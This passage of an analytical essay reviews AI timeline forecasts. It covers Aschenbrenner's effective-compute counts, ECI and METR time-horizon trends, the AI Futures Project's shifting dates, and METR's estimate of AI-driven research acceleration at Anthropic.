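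Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026. Extending the 14-point trend from GPT-5 gives about 168, so Fable 5.2 was roughly half a year ahead of that trend.

To turn such scores into task lengths, forecasters need another fitted line. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, compared an early version of the capability score with METR's results and found

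$$h = e^{3.69C - 4.58}$$

with h in minutes and an R² of 0.85. C is in the paper's own units, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Those two are 20 ECI points apart, so one doubling of the time horizon takes about 4.5 ECI points.

At that rate, 6 points a year means task length doubles every 9 months, close to the 8.6 months from the compute fit. A gain of 14 points a year means it doubles every 3.8 months, close to METR's latest 3.6. This somewhat supports the view that most of the unexplained growth arrived with reasoning models. The evidence is only suggestive, because labs moved their best people and ideas to reasoning models, so the slower series partly reflects neglect.

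The conversion assumes that one number can represent a model's ability at everything. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both have an ECI of 150, but METR estimates their time horizons at 2 hours 17 minutes and about 5 hours, respectively. Ho and colleagues noticed that Claude models tend to do better at coding than their overall score implies, and METR's tasks are mostly coding.

It also assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the data behind it, which stopped at horizons of a few hours. So far the line has held up surprisingly well. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 converts to about 36 hours, close to the reported working week. Fable 5.2's 174 converts to about 124 hours, or three working weeks, though an error of three ECI points either way would put it anywhere between two and five weeks. Fable 5.2 did not meet the employee standard in Hong's trial, which is a reason not to read the figure as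 three weeks of an ordinary job.

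## Whether the original 2027 dates survive the revised count

Aschenbrenner's forecast rests on two claims that could fail separately. The first is that by the end of 2027 labs would train models with about five orders of magnitude (OOMs) more base effective compute than GPT-4. The second is that those OOMs, together with unhobbling, would produce a model that can do an AI researcher's job. Reasoning models complicate both claims because the date depends on whether their gains count as base effective compute or as unhobbling.

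### An audit after one year

In June 2025, Nathan Delisle checked the essay's drivers against public data. For compute, Delisle started from Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and let it grow by half an OOM a year from the model's release in March 2023:

$$C(t) = 2.1 \times 10^{25} \times 10^{0.5t}$$

where C is training compute in FLOP and t is the number of years since then. The table compares this line with the estimates Epoch AI had published by mid-2025, which Delisle also used:

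| Model | Estimated compute, in FLOP | The line at that date | Gap | Epoch AI's confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | +0.4 OOMs | High |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | −0.2 OOMs | Speculative |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | −0.5 OOMs | Low |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | −0.8 OOMs | High, but still in training |

Delisle concluded that the trend was plausible but uneven. Some of these gaps mean very little. Epoch AI had no direct information about GPT-4.5, so it inferred the model's compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, or 0.34 OOMs. A later outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would move GPT-4.5 from half an OOM below the trend line to 0.3 above it. The method is also partly circular here, because if GPT-4.5 had scored better, Epoch AI would have estimated more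 compute, and the forecast about compute would have looked more accurate.

Delisle tried to explain away the largest gap, for Meta's Behemoth, by arguing that optimizer updates, communication between chips and other overhead could raise its real total two- to sixfold, which would bring it close to the line. But communication isn't arithmetic, and a count that includes overhead for Behemoth has to include it for GPT-4, which would also raise the line.

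For algorithmic efficiency, Delisle multiplied cautious estimates of the gains from better optimizers (1.5), sparse models that use only some of their parameters on each token (2) and better data (1.2), which gives about 3.5. The most optimistic published figures gave about 10. Delisle spread these gains over "15 months since GPT-4" and got 0.4 to 0.8 OOMs a year, in line with Aschenbrenner's 0.5. But by June 2025, 27 months had passed, which lowers the range to 0.24 to 0.44 OOMs a year. Even these rates may be too high, since one of the papers on sparse models dates from 2021, early enough for OpenAI to have used its ideas in GPT-4. A commenter on the audit added that few of the optimizers that promise big savings are ever used in large training runs. Aschenbrenner's rate is still reasonable, but mainly because statistical studies of pretraining find a gain of about threefold a year.

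The figure for unhobbling is the weakest of the three. Delisle estimated 0.56 OOMs a year, with a range of 0.2 to 0.9, and called the method heuristic and unrigorous. Aschenbrenner's chapter doesn't contain the target of half an OOM a year that this estimate seems to confirm. The calculation also wrongly treats a ratio of scores as a ratio of compute. For example, the audit lists a 4.5-fold jump for R1-Zero because DeepSeek first reported that RL raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 71.0%.

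The compute count leaves out OpenAI's o1 and o3. Epoch AI couldn't infer their training compute from their scores, because the models also use a lot of compute at inference. Yet R1-Zero's improvement from reinforcement learning (RL) is counted under unhobbling. This accounting is defensible, but it allowed Delisle to find all three drivers roughly on track without knowing how much compute some of the best models at the time had used.

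Delisle also found that investment, chip production and power for AI as a whole were near Aschenbrenner's projections. The largest single training clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 chips, while Aschenbrenner's trend implied roughly 300,000, so they were 0.3 to 0.5 OOMs behind. Revenue was several months behind schedule.

### Extending the compute line

Delisle's line reaches about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. The largest training run with a public estimate is probably GPT-6 Astra's. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites New York Times figures of nearly an octillion calculations for that run, 50 million times the 18 quintillion for GPT-1. That works out to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

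| Date | The line, in FLOP | Largest known run | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | Grok 3, 4.6 × 10²⁶ | +0.4 OOMs |
| July 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ | +0.2 OOMs |
| September 2026 | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | GPT-6 Astra, about 9 × 10²⁶ | −0.1 OOMs |
| December 2026 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | GPT-6 Astra, about 9 × 10²⁶ | −0.2 OOMs |

This is a very good prediction for a straight line drawn from a single model. GPT-6 Astra used about 43 times as much compute as GPT-4, and the line predicted 55 times. A steeper line would have been less accurate. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have reached 8.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, almost a full OOM more than any known run.

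The record has grown more slowly recently, by 0.29 OOMs in the year and a half between Grok 3 and GPT-6 Astra, or 0.19 OOMs a year. xAI's Grok 3 was above the trend line, and the trend line then caught up with the record. A lab may have done a larger training run in secret, and every number in the table is an estimate.

The answer also depends on whether "frontier" means the biggest models or the best ones. In September 2025, Epoch AI noted that most state-of-the-art models released since GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute. The line had risen 18-fold by then, so most of the best models were at least about 0.8 OOMs behind it. The biggest models were not clearly better. Transformer reports that evaluators didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, although xAI had pretrained it on more data than any other model. Epoch AI correctly expected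 OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6. By these estimates, GPT-6 Astra used about 14 times as much compute as GPT-4.5.

Anthropic, by contrast, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its 2026 Claude models, which was about a full OOM below the trend line by mid-year. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, a forum post from June 2026, is one of the few retrospectives that stated in advance what would count as failure. It grades the essay's scaling forecast "on track" but says the grade will change to "wrong" if the next frontier generation lands more than one OOM below the trend. The line passed 10²⁷ FLOP in late July. If the trend means physical compute, any later Claude model that used less than 10²⁶ FLOP meets the condition, provided it counts as frontier. GPT-6 Astra doesn't come close to meeting it. The criterion therefore gives opposite results for two leading labs,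 because it wasn't written with such a large divergence in mind.

A shortage of hardware can't explain the smaller runs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site could do the equivalent of over 20 GPT-4 training runs a month, and expected xAI's Colossus 2 to more than double that by the end of 2026. At 40 a month, a single site could complete a run of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in under two months. Lee also expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to do over 225 a month by the end of 2027, enough to finish a run on the line at that date, 5.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, in about five weeks. Aschenbrenner was right that companies would build the machines, but he didn't foresee how much of that capacity they would use for things other than one giant training run.

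### The count under three rules

Suppose a forecaster applies different accounting rules to the same model, GPT-6 Astra, and asks when each count will reach 4.8 OOMs above GPT-4. The essay's own trend of one OOM a year adds 4.8 OOMs between GPT-4's release and the end of 2027, so it meets the original date.

GPT-6 Astra's training compute is 1.63 OOMs above GPT-4's. Better algorithms, at half an OOM a year, add another 1.74. OpenAI hasn't said how it divided the compute between pretraining and RL, so the pretraining rows below assume that half went to RL, the split xAI showed for Grok 4. The dates assume that compute and efficiency keep growing at their average rates since GPT-4, and that reasoning adds a one-time gain.

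| What goes into the count | OOMs above GPT-4 in September 2026 | Date it reaches 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The essay's trend | 3.5 | December 2027 |
| Pretraining only | 3.1 | August 2028 |
| All training compute | 3.4 | February 2028 |
| Pretraining, plus 1 OOM for reasoning | 4.1 | July 2027 |
| All training, plus 2 OOMs of thinking at a weight of 0.7 | 4.8 | September 2026 |
| All training, plus 4 OOMs of thinking at a weight of 0.7 | 6.2 | 2025 |

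Counting all training compute instead of just pretraining changes the date by only six months, because including RL doubles the total. Adding inference has a much bigger effect. In Aschenbrenner's table, two OOMs of thinking corresponds to tens of thousands of tokens per problem, and four OOMs to millions. Today's models can use either amount. The weight of 0.7 on inference OOMs is Ord's, and his range of 0.5 to 1 gives totals from 4.4 OOMs (with two OOMs of inference) to 7.4 (with four).

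The row with one OOM for reasoning uses Epoch AI's central estimate of the compute-equivalent gain, which already includes the benefit of longer thinking. It's the most believable way to add reasoning to the count, since it relies on measured benchmark scores of reasoning models rather than on rates taken largely from board games and repeated sampling. This row keeps the date in 2027, but Epoch AI's range of zero to two OOMs would put the date anywhere from mid-2026 to August 2028.

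Other assumptions matter as much as the rule:

- If the largest runs keep growing at 0.19 OOMs a year, the count of all training compute reaches 4.8 OOMs in autumn 2028 instead of February.
- If algorithms have improved tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess, that count had already passed 5 OOMs by September 2026. The tenfold figure includes post-training, however, so it brings in gains from reasoning through the efficiency column.
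- A lab that had reached only 10²⁶ FLOP by September 2026 would be 2.4 OOMs above GPT-4, and on course for early 2030.

That last result is absurd if the lab is Anthropic and its models are as good as OpenAI's. Better algorithms may well be the explanation, since the company itself credits them. But if a forecaster infers a lab's efficiency from how good its models are, the count will match the lab's progress whatever its compute was, so the forecaster can no longer use it to test the forecast. A test requires a measurement of efficiency that doesn't depend on the ability in question, such as training runs with old and new methods at the same compute.

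There's a more basic problem with the inference rows. Aschenbrenner treated thinking time as part of the unhobbling that had to come on top of the OOMs, so a forecaster who adds it to the count has to add it to the requirement as well. Four OOMs of thinking at a weight of 0.7 add 2.8 to both:

$$3.4 + 2.8 = 6.2 \qquad \text{against} \qquad 4.8 + 2.8 = 7.6$$

The shortfall is 1.4 OOMs, the same as without inference, and the date returns to February 2028. If models could so far use only two of those four OOMs well, the shortfall would be 2.8 OOMs and the date would be around mid-2029, unless thinking time kept growing. So the 2025 and 2026 dates in the table come entirely from adding a new kind of compute to what labs have without adding it to what they need.

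### Foresight or moved columns?

*From GPT-4 to AGI* describes reasoning models better than most forecasts describe an unreleased technology. Aschenbrenner predicted the test-time compute overhang and that RL would help models use it. He also explained in a note why ordinary pretraining hadn't already taught the skill: the internet contains very little text in which somebody records a month of thoughts about one problem, so models would need a new kind of training. He wrote that a remote-worker AI would need base models somewhat better than GPT-4, but "possibly not even that much better". On that view, the forecast isn't weakened by the fact that the best models of 2025 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, because labs had found a route that needed less compute, as he had said they might.

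*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) makes this case most strongly, arguing that he predicted a category of model that didn't yet exist, before even the labs had agreed on the idea. Outsiders can't easily check what the labs believed, and Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI until that spring, so he may have known more than his readers. These doubts affect how much credit he deserves, but not whether the forecast was on record in time.

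The opposing case is that reasoning produced the gains the essay had expected from bigger training runs. From late 2024 to late 2025, the best models improved at mathematics and science mostly through RL and longer thinking, while the compute behind them fell below the essay's trend line. A defender who responds by counting reasoning toward the five OOMs is reclassifying a gain after seeing where the forecast fell short.

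*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* acknowledges that gains driven mainly by RL complicate the claim that scaling is lawful, but says they don't break it. Little could then refute the claim. If progress from larger pretraining runs supports it, and progress without them doesn't count against it, the claim amounts to saying that AI will keep improving.

The other retrospectives don't settle the matter. The June 2026 scorecard bases its scaling verdict on Delisle's audit, which was a year old by then, so the two are one piece of evidence. The scorecard estimates that AI wrote more than 30% of its text and says that Claude gathered much of the evidence. Jamie Harris's March 2026 evaluation, which the scorecard also cites, left most of the analysis to Claude. A language model that searches the web for evidence about an influential essay will find many pages that repeat the essay's framing.

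A better test is whether the forecaster still counts reasoning toward the total when doing so no longer supports the original date. In September 2025, the best models were at least 0.8 OOMs of compute behind the line, and reasoning was worth about one OOM, so counting it filled the gap almost exactly and kept the 2027 date. A year later, GPT-6 Astra was nearly back on the line before counting reasoning. Adding the same OOM should then have made the date about a year earlier than it would be without reasoning. Anyone who kept 2027 unchanged throughout was counting reasoning in 2025, when it covered a shortfall, and ignoring it in 2026.

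Aschenbrenner thought that releasing the overhang could bring the date forward. Models can now work productively through millions of tokens, so much of the overhang is gone, but the date has not moved from 2027 to 2026. Either thinking time helped less than he guessed, or the job requires more than he thought.

The essay named the mechanism in advance, but its date is still too early. Under its own rules, which count reasoning as unhobbling, the base total reaches its target between February and August 2028, two to eight months late. That is a small miss for a four-year forecast, and it falls within the slower variant in the second chapter. It is also well within the essay's error bars, which allow one to three OOMs for algorithms alone, since a difference of one OOM shifts the date by about a year.

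Recounting the OOMs cannot show whether the target is high enough, because Aschenbrenner based the target on his analogy with a child growing up. In an addendum to the chapter, he also offered a fallback argument that people should be uncertain about how many OOMs artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs, rather than how many years. He expected over ten OOMs in the 2020s before money, chips and easy algorithmic gains ran short, so if five OOMs turn out to be too few, the next few would still come quickly. This argument is reasonable, but it supports "probably this decade" rather than 2027.

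The definition of success can also change. Aschenbrenner's test was a system that could *fully* do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Under the scorecard, his date is wrong only if no system has automated "a meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering by January 2028, and its author has asked readers to suggest what "meaningful" should mean. Kwa's model assumed that AI could already do 25% to 50% of the work in January 2026. If that share counts as meaningful, the forecast may have come true before the scorecard was written, even though labs still employed thousands of people to do the rest.

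## How predictions made from the revised counts have fared

Aschenbrenner made his forecast before OpenAI released a reasoning model. Forecasters who revised the count in 2025 and early 2026 had seen such models, and several of them expected the fast gains to fade once reinforcement learning (RL) required a lot of compute. The gains haven't faded yet, although as far as outsiders can tell, RL has reached or nearly reached that point.

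### Would progress slow once RL caught up?

In May 2025, Epoch AI predicted that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would match that of the largest training runs "perhaps within a year" and would then have to grow more slowly. Epoch added that progress in reasoning models "may slow down after this point as well".

The compute part of the prediction has held up. xAI's own chart shows Grok 4 reaching that point two months later. The low totals Anthropic disclosed for most of its 2026 models rule out continued tenfold growth every four months at that company. This doesn't prove that RL hit the predicted ceiling, because Anthropic may have found better uses for its chips.

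The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a rough test of the part of the prediction about progress. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, when the record was rising by about 14 points a year. The record would have reached about 164 in November 2026 if that rate had lasted until April 2026, about when RL should have caught up, and had then dropped to 8 points a year, roughly the rate before reasoning models. With no slowdown, it would have reached about 168. Claude Fable 5.2 actually scored 174, and the uncertainty in a single score is only a few points.

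The forecast of RL compute was good, but it predicted progress poorly because other gains more than offset the slower growth in RL compute. Epoch AI had allowed for this and said only that progress "may" slow, so the outcome counts more against anyone who planned on a slowdown than against the original forecast.

Ord was gloomier in October 2025. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to using as much compute for RL as for pretraining. One more tenfold increase in RL compute might bring another jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, he thought, but further jumps would no longer be cheap. He gave no date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and didn't say that timelines should lengthen, but his conclusion that labs "may have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence" suggests that they should.

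His claim about cheap RL is probably right, although outsiders still have no separate RL figures for those three companies. The conclusion about intelligence also depended on a forecast that pretraining would stay stalled, which was wrong. OpenAI went back to much larger training runs with GPT-6 Astra, and longer chains of thought can't explain that model's big gains on tests without written reasoning.

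Nobody has tested Ord's other claim, that RL alone can't produce another jump as big as the one between GPT generations. A lab would have no reason to scale RL alone while pretraining still improves its models.

### Would task length grow more slowly?

A post on the forum LessWrong in early 2026 made a more specific prediction, about METR's time horizon. After METR's January update, the author estimated that horizons were doubling every 3.5 months, or growing tenfold a year. The author's best guess was that growth would start to slow in 2026 and return to one doubling every seven months in 2027, because labs had achieved the faster growth by scaling up RL from a low base and could probably keep doing that for not much more than another year.

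The slowdown hadn't shown up by December. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra came out just over nine months later. Doubling every 3.5 months would have brought the horizon to about 32 hours by then, and doubling every seven months to about 13. The reported figure was a working week, or about 40 hours. Horizon estimates are often off by a factor of two, so there could have been a mild slowdown, but a full return to the old rate is hard to reconcile with these figures. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November also suggests that growth hasn't returned to the old rate, but it is fitted over a long stretch of releases, so a slowdown that began this autumn would barely change it. The prediction for 2027 can't be checked yet.

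The author had also written that if the forecast was wrong, the most likely reason was that AI had become useful enough to speed up AI research. The author expected this to happen at horizons of around six months of work, which models would reach in early 2028 if the fast trend continued, and expected labs to then do research about twice as fast. METR estimated that Anthropic was already getting a speedup nearly that large in autumn 2026, when the best measured horizon was about a week.

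Ajeya Cotra of METR expected fast growth but still guessed too low. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra reached roughly 40 hours in September. Cotra had already raised the forecast to more than 100 hours after seeing Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Fable 5.2's ECI score converts to about 124 hours, but that figure is an extrapolation and can't show whether the revised forecast was right.

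### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project has published more dated forecasts than anyone else in this debate, and its dates have moved later and then earlier again. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 before the scenario came out, and other authors' medians were later still.

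The team's later forecasts use different milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A harder milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, at which point the company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
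| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Coding automation to superintelligence | Most likely in 2027; Kokotajlo's median 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Medians of late 2029 (Kokotajlo) and early 2032 (Eli Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the authors) |

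Comparing the most likely year for one milestone with the median year for another can easily misstate how much a forecast has changed. After several newspapers reported the December dates as a delay, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* said the coverage contained substantial errors.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their team's own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February, they found that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the events set in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, more data had raised the figure to about 75%. Progress varied widely between categories. The team estimated that the speedup of AI research, which drives the scenario, was at only 17% of the predicted level, partly because they had since lowered their estimate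 of where it started.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates forward again in April. Kokotajlo now thought METR's horizon was doubling every four months instead of every 5.5, and Lifland chose 4.5. Both cited the new task suite and the latest models. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

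A threefold cut in the required horizon removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months per doubling. By this rough calculation, a third of Kokotajlo's 18-month shift came from a change in what he thought the job requires. That's a legitimate reason to move a date, but it is a judgment about one model that could not have come from extrapolating a trend.

By August, the team preferred a different measure, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the current speedup at 2, expected the excess over 1 to double every five months, and set the bar for an Automated Coder at 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028, close to his April forecast. The starting value was very uncertain. A METR study had found speedups of only 4% to 20%, while Anthropic's employees reported an average speedup of fourfold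 in an April survey. METR thought its figure was too low, because developers who expected a lot of help from AI were less willing to take part.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The evidence that moved the dates to 2027 came from METR staff who worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work.

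METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called the estimate highly uncertain and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the reason. It guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

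The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. To explain the 1.4 figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

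The public ECI record agrees with the lower number. It rose 24 points in the 15 months from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, or about 19 points a year, which is 1.4 times the earlier trend. This comparison uses only two models, and the result depends heavily on which endpoints are chosen. When Anthropic made a similar calculation in the spring, it found that progress had sped up 1.9-fold if the trend broke at Opus 4.5, and 4.3-fold if it broke at Opus 4.6, released less than three months later.

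Unreleased models strengthen the case for a real acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no other change in the rate of progress. The internal models METR added make that reading much harder to defend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

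Outsiders can't check most of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions. It lists the kinds of evidence it had to leave out and acknowledges that much of that evidence has more than one plausible interpretation. The redactions cover METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to trust its finding that there are no obvious obstacles to further acceleration.

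Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR's staff didn't fully agree among themselves either, and that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

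### From a doubled pace to a date in 2027

A doubling of overall progress implies a much bigger boost to researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out from effective compute. Let physical compute grow by a orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year and efficiency by b. If the total doubles its growth while a stays the same, efficiency has to speed up by

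$$\frac{2(a+b) - a}{b} = 2 + \frac{a}{b}$$

With a at 0.6 and b at 1, the factor is 2.6. Cotra gets 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused the whole speedup. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so if labor and experiments matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times, to produce this speedup. New ideas also get harder to find, so the boost to labor has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace. Cotra's rough estimate of today's boost is tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff report about twelvefold, but surveys of this kind are weak evidence, and relying on them also made the August forecast very uncertain.

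Lifland and colleagues published their revision on 10 November, five days after METR's report, which they call the biggest influence on the revision. They converted METR's figures to a 1.7-fold speedup from AI, which they calculated was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Nine months earlier, the speedup of research had been the scenario's weakest prediction. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

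Three simple methods give similar dates. If progress continues at its recent pace without speeding up further, it reaches the milestone by the end of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks it has automated gives late 2027, and extending its employees' reported speedups gives mid-2028. All three methods rely on data from the same company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. In the team's full model, simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup have a median date of February 2027, but the dates are later in simulations that also match a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May.

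Everything rests heavily on the 1.7. The table applies METR's 80% share, on a logarithmic scale, to its other results:

| Basis for the pace of progress | Overall speedup | Speedup from AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | 1.08 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.31 |
| METR's main AECI estimate | 1.9 | 1.67 |
| Highest alternative analysis | 2.9 | 2.34 |

Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. If the figure for all developers is more accurate, he was about right and the result is much less surprising. The 80% share is also a guess, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it.

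The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such a slowdown in September. If labs slow down and 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, the forecast will be untested, and people will probably argue about whether the slowdown was large enough to explain the result.

### The case for later dates

The strongest reason to expect later dates is that METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, and models still do far worse on open-ended work than their time horizons suggest. Chan and Huamani report METR's understanding that AI can't yet do major work on the core of Anthropic's training process without human help, although the company's researchers saw signs that this could change soon.

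Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave only about a 6% chance that Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 would come true. With weeks to go, that skepticism looks justified. The prediction's likely failure is also a reason to discount confident predictions from inside the labs, which the AI Futures Project counted in April as modest evidence for earlier dates.

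Greenblatt argued in 2025 that AI was unlikely to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, and that fully automating AI research by then would probably take a trend-breaking advance. GPT-6 Astra can probably do tasks of four to seven hours with that reliability. A month of work is about 167 hours, so task length would have to double another 4.6 to 5.4 times. If it doubles every 3.6 months, models will reach month-long tasks between January and April 2028. At the old rate of seven months, they would reach them in 2029. His first claim now looks about as likely to be wrong as right, but he expected full automation to take more time after that.

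Even people who take METR's report seriously disagree about whether a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability at somewhat under 50% and worries that others are overreacting. He argues that the labs had been describing this acceleration for months, so anyone whose forecast jumped in November should have moved it earlier. Kokotajlo gave even odds by the end of 2028 in August, but in November, after METR's report, he thought 2027 likely. His forecast could move back after another report.

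Ege Erdil, who made Epoch AI's estimate of DeepSeek-R1's RL compute, expects full automation much later. In a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. The two estimates are consistent if progress depends heavily on growth in compute. Labs can expand compute at the current rate for only a few more years before the cost reaches trillions of dollars, so if AI hasn't taken over research by then, the remaining steps could take a decade or more.

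Comparing 2040 with 2027 exaggerates the disagreement, because 2040 is the date for full automation and 2027 is the date for a superhuman AI researcher. Erdil gives a 20% chance that AI will beat top experts at nearly everything before 2029, while the AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance before 2028. That gap is still large, but it should narrow over the next year. If Anthropic's pace stays at twice the old rate without rising further, the feedback from AI research is weaker than in the November forecasts, even if the 1.7 figure was right.
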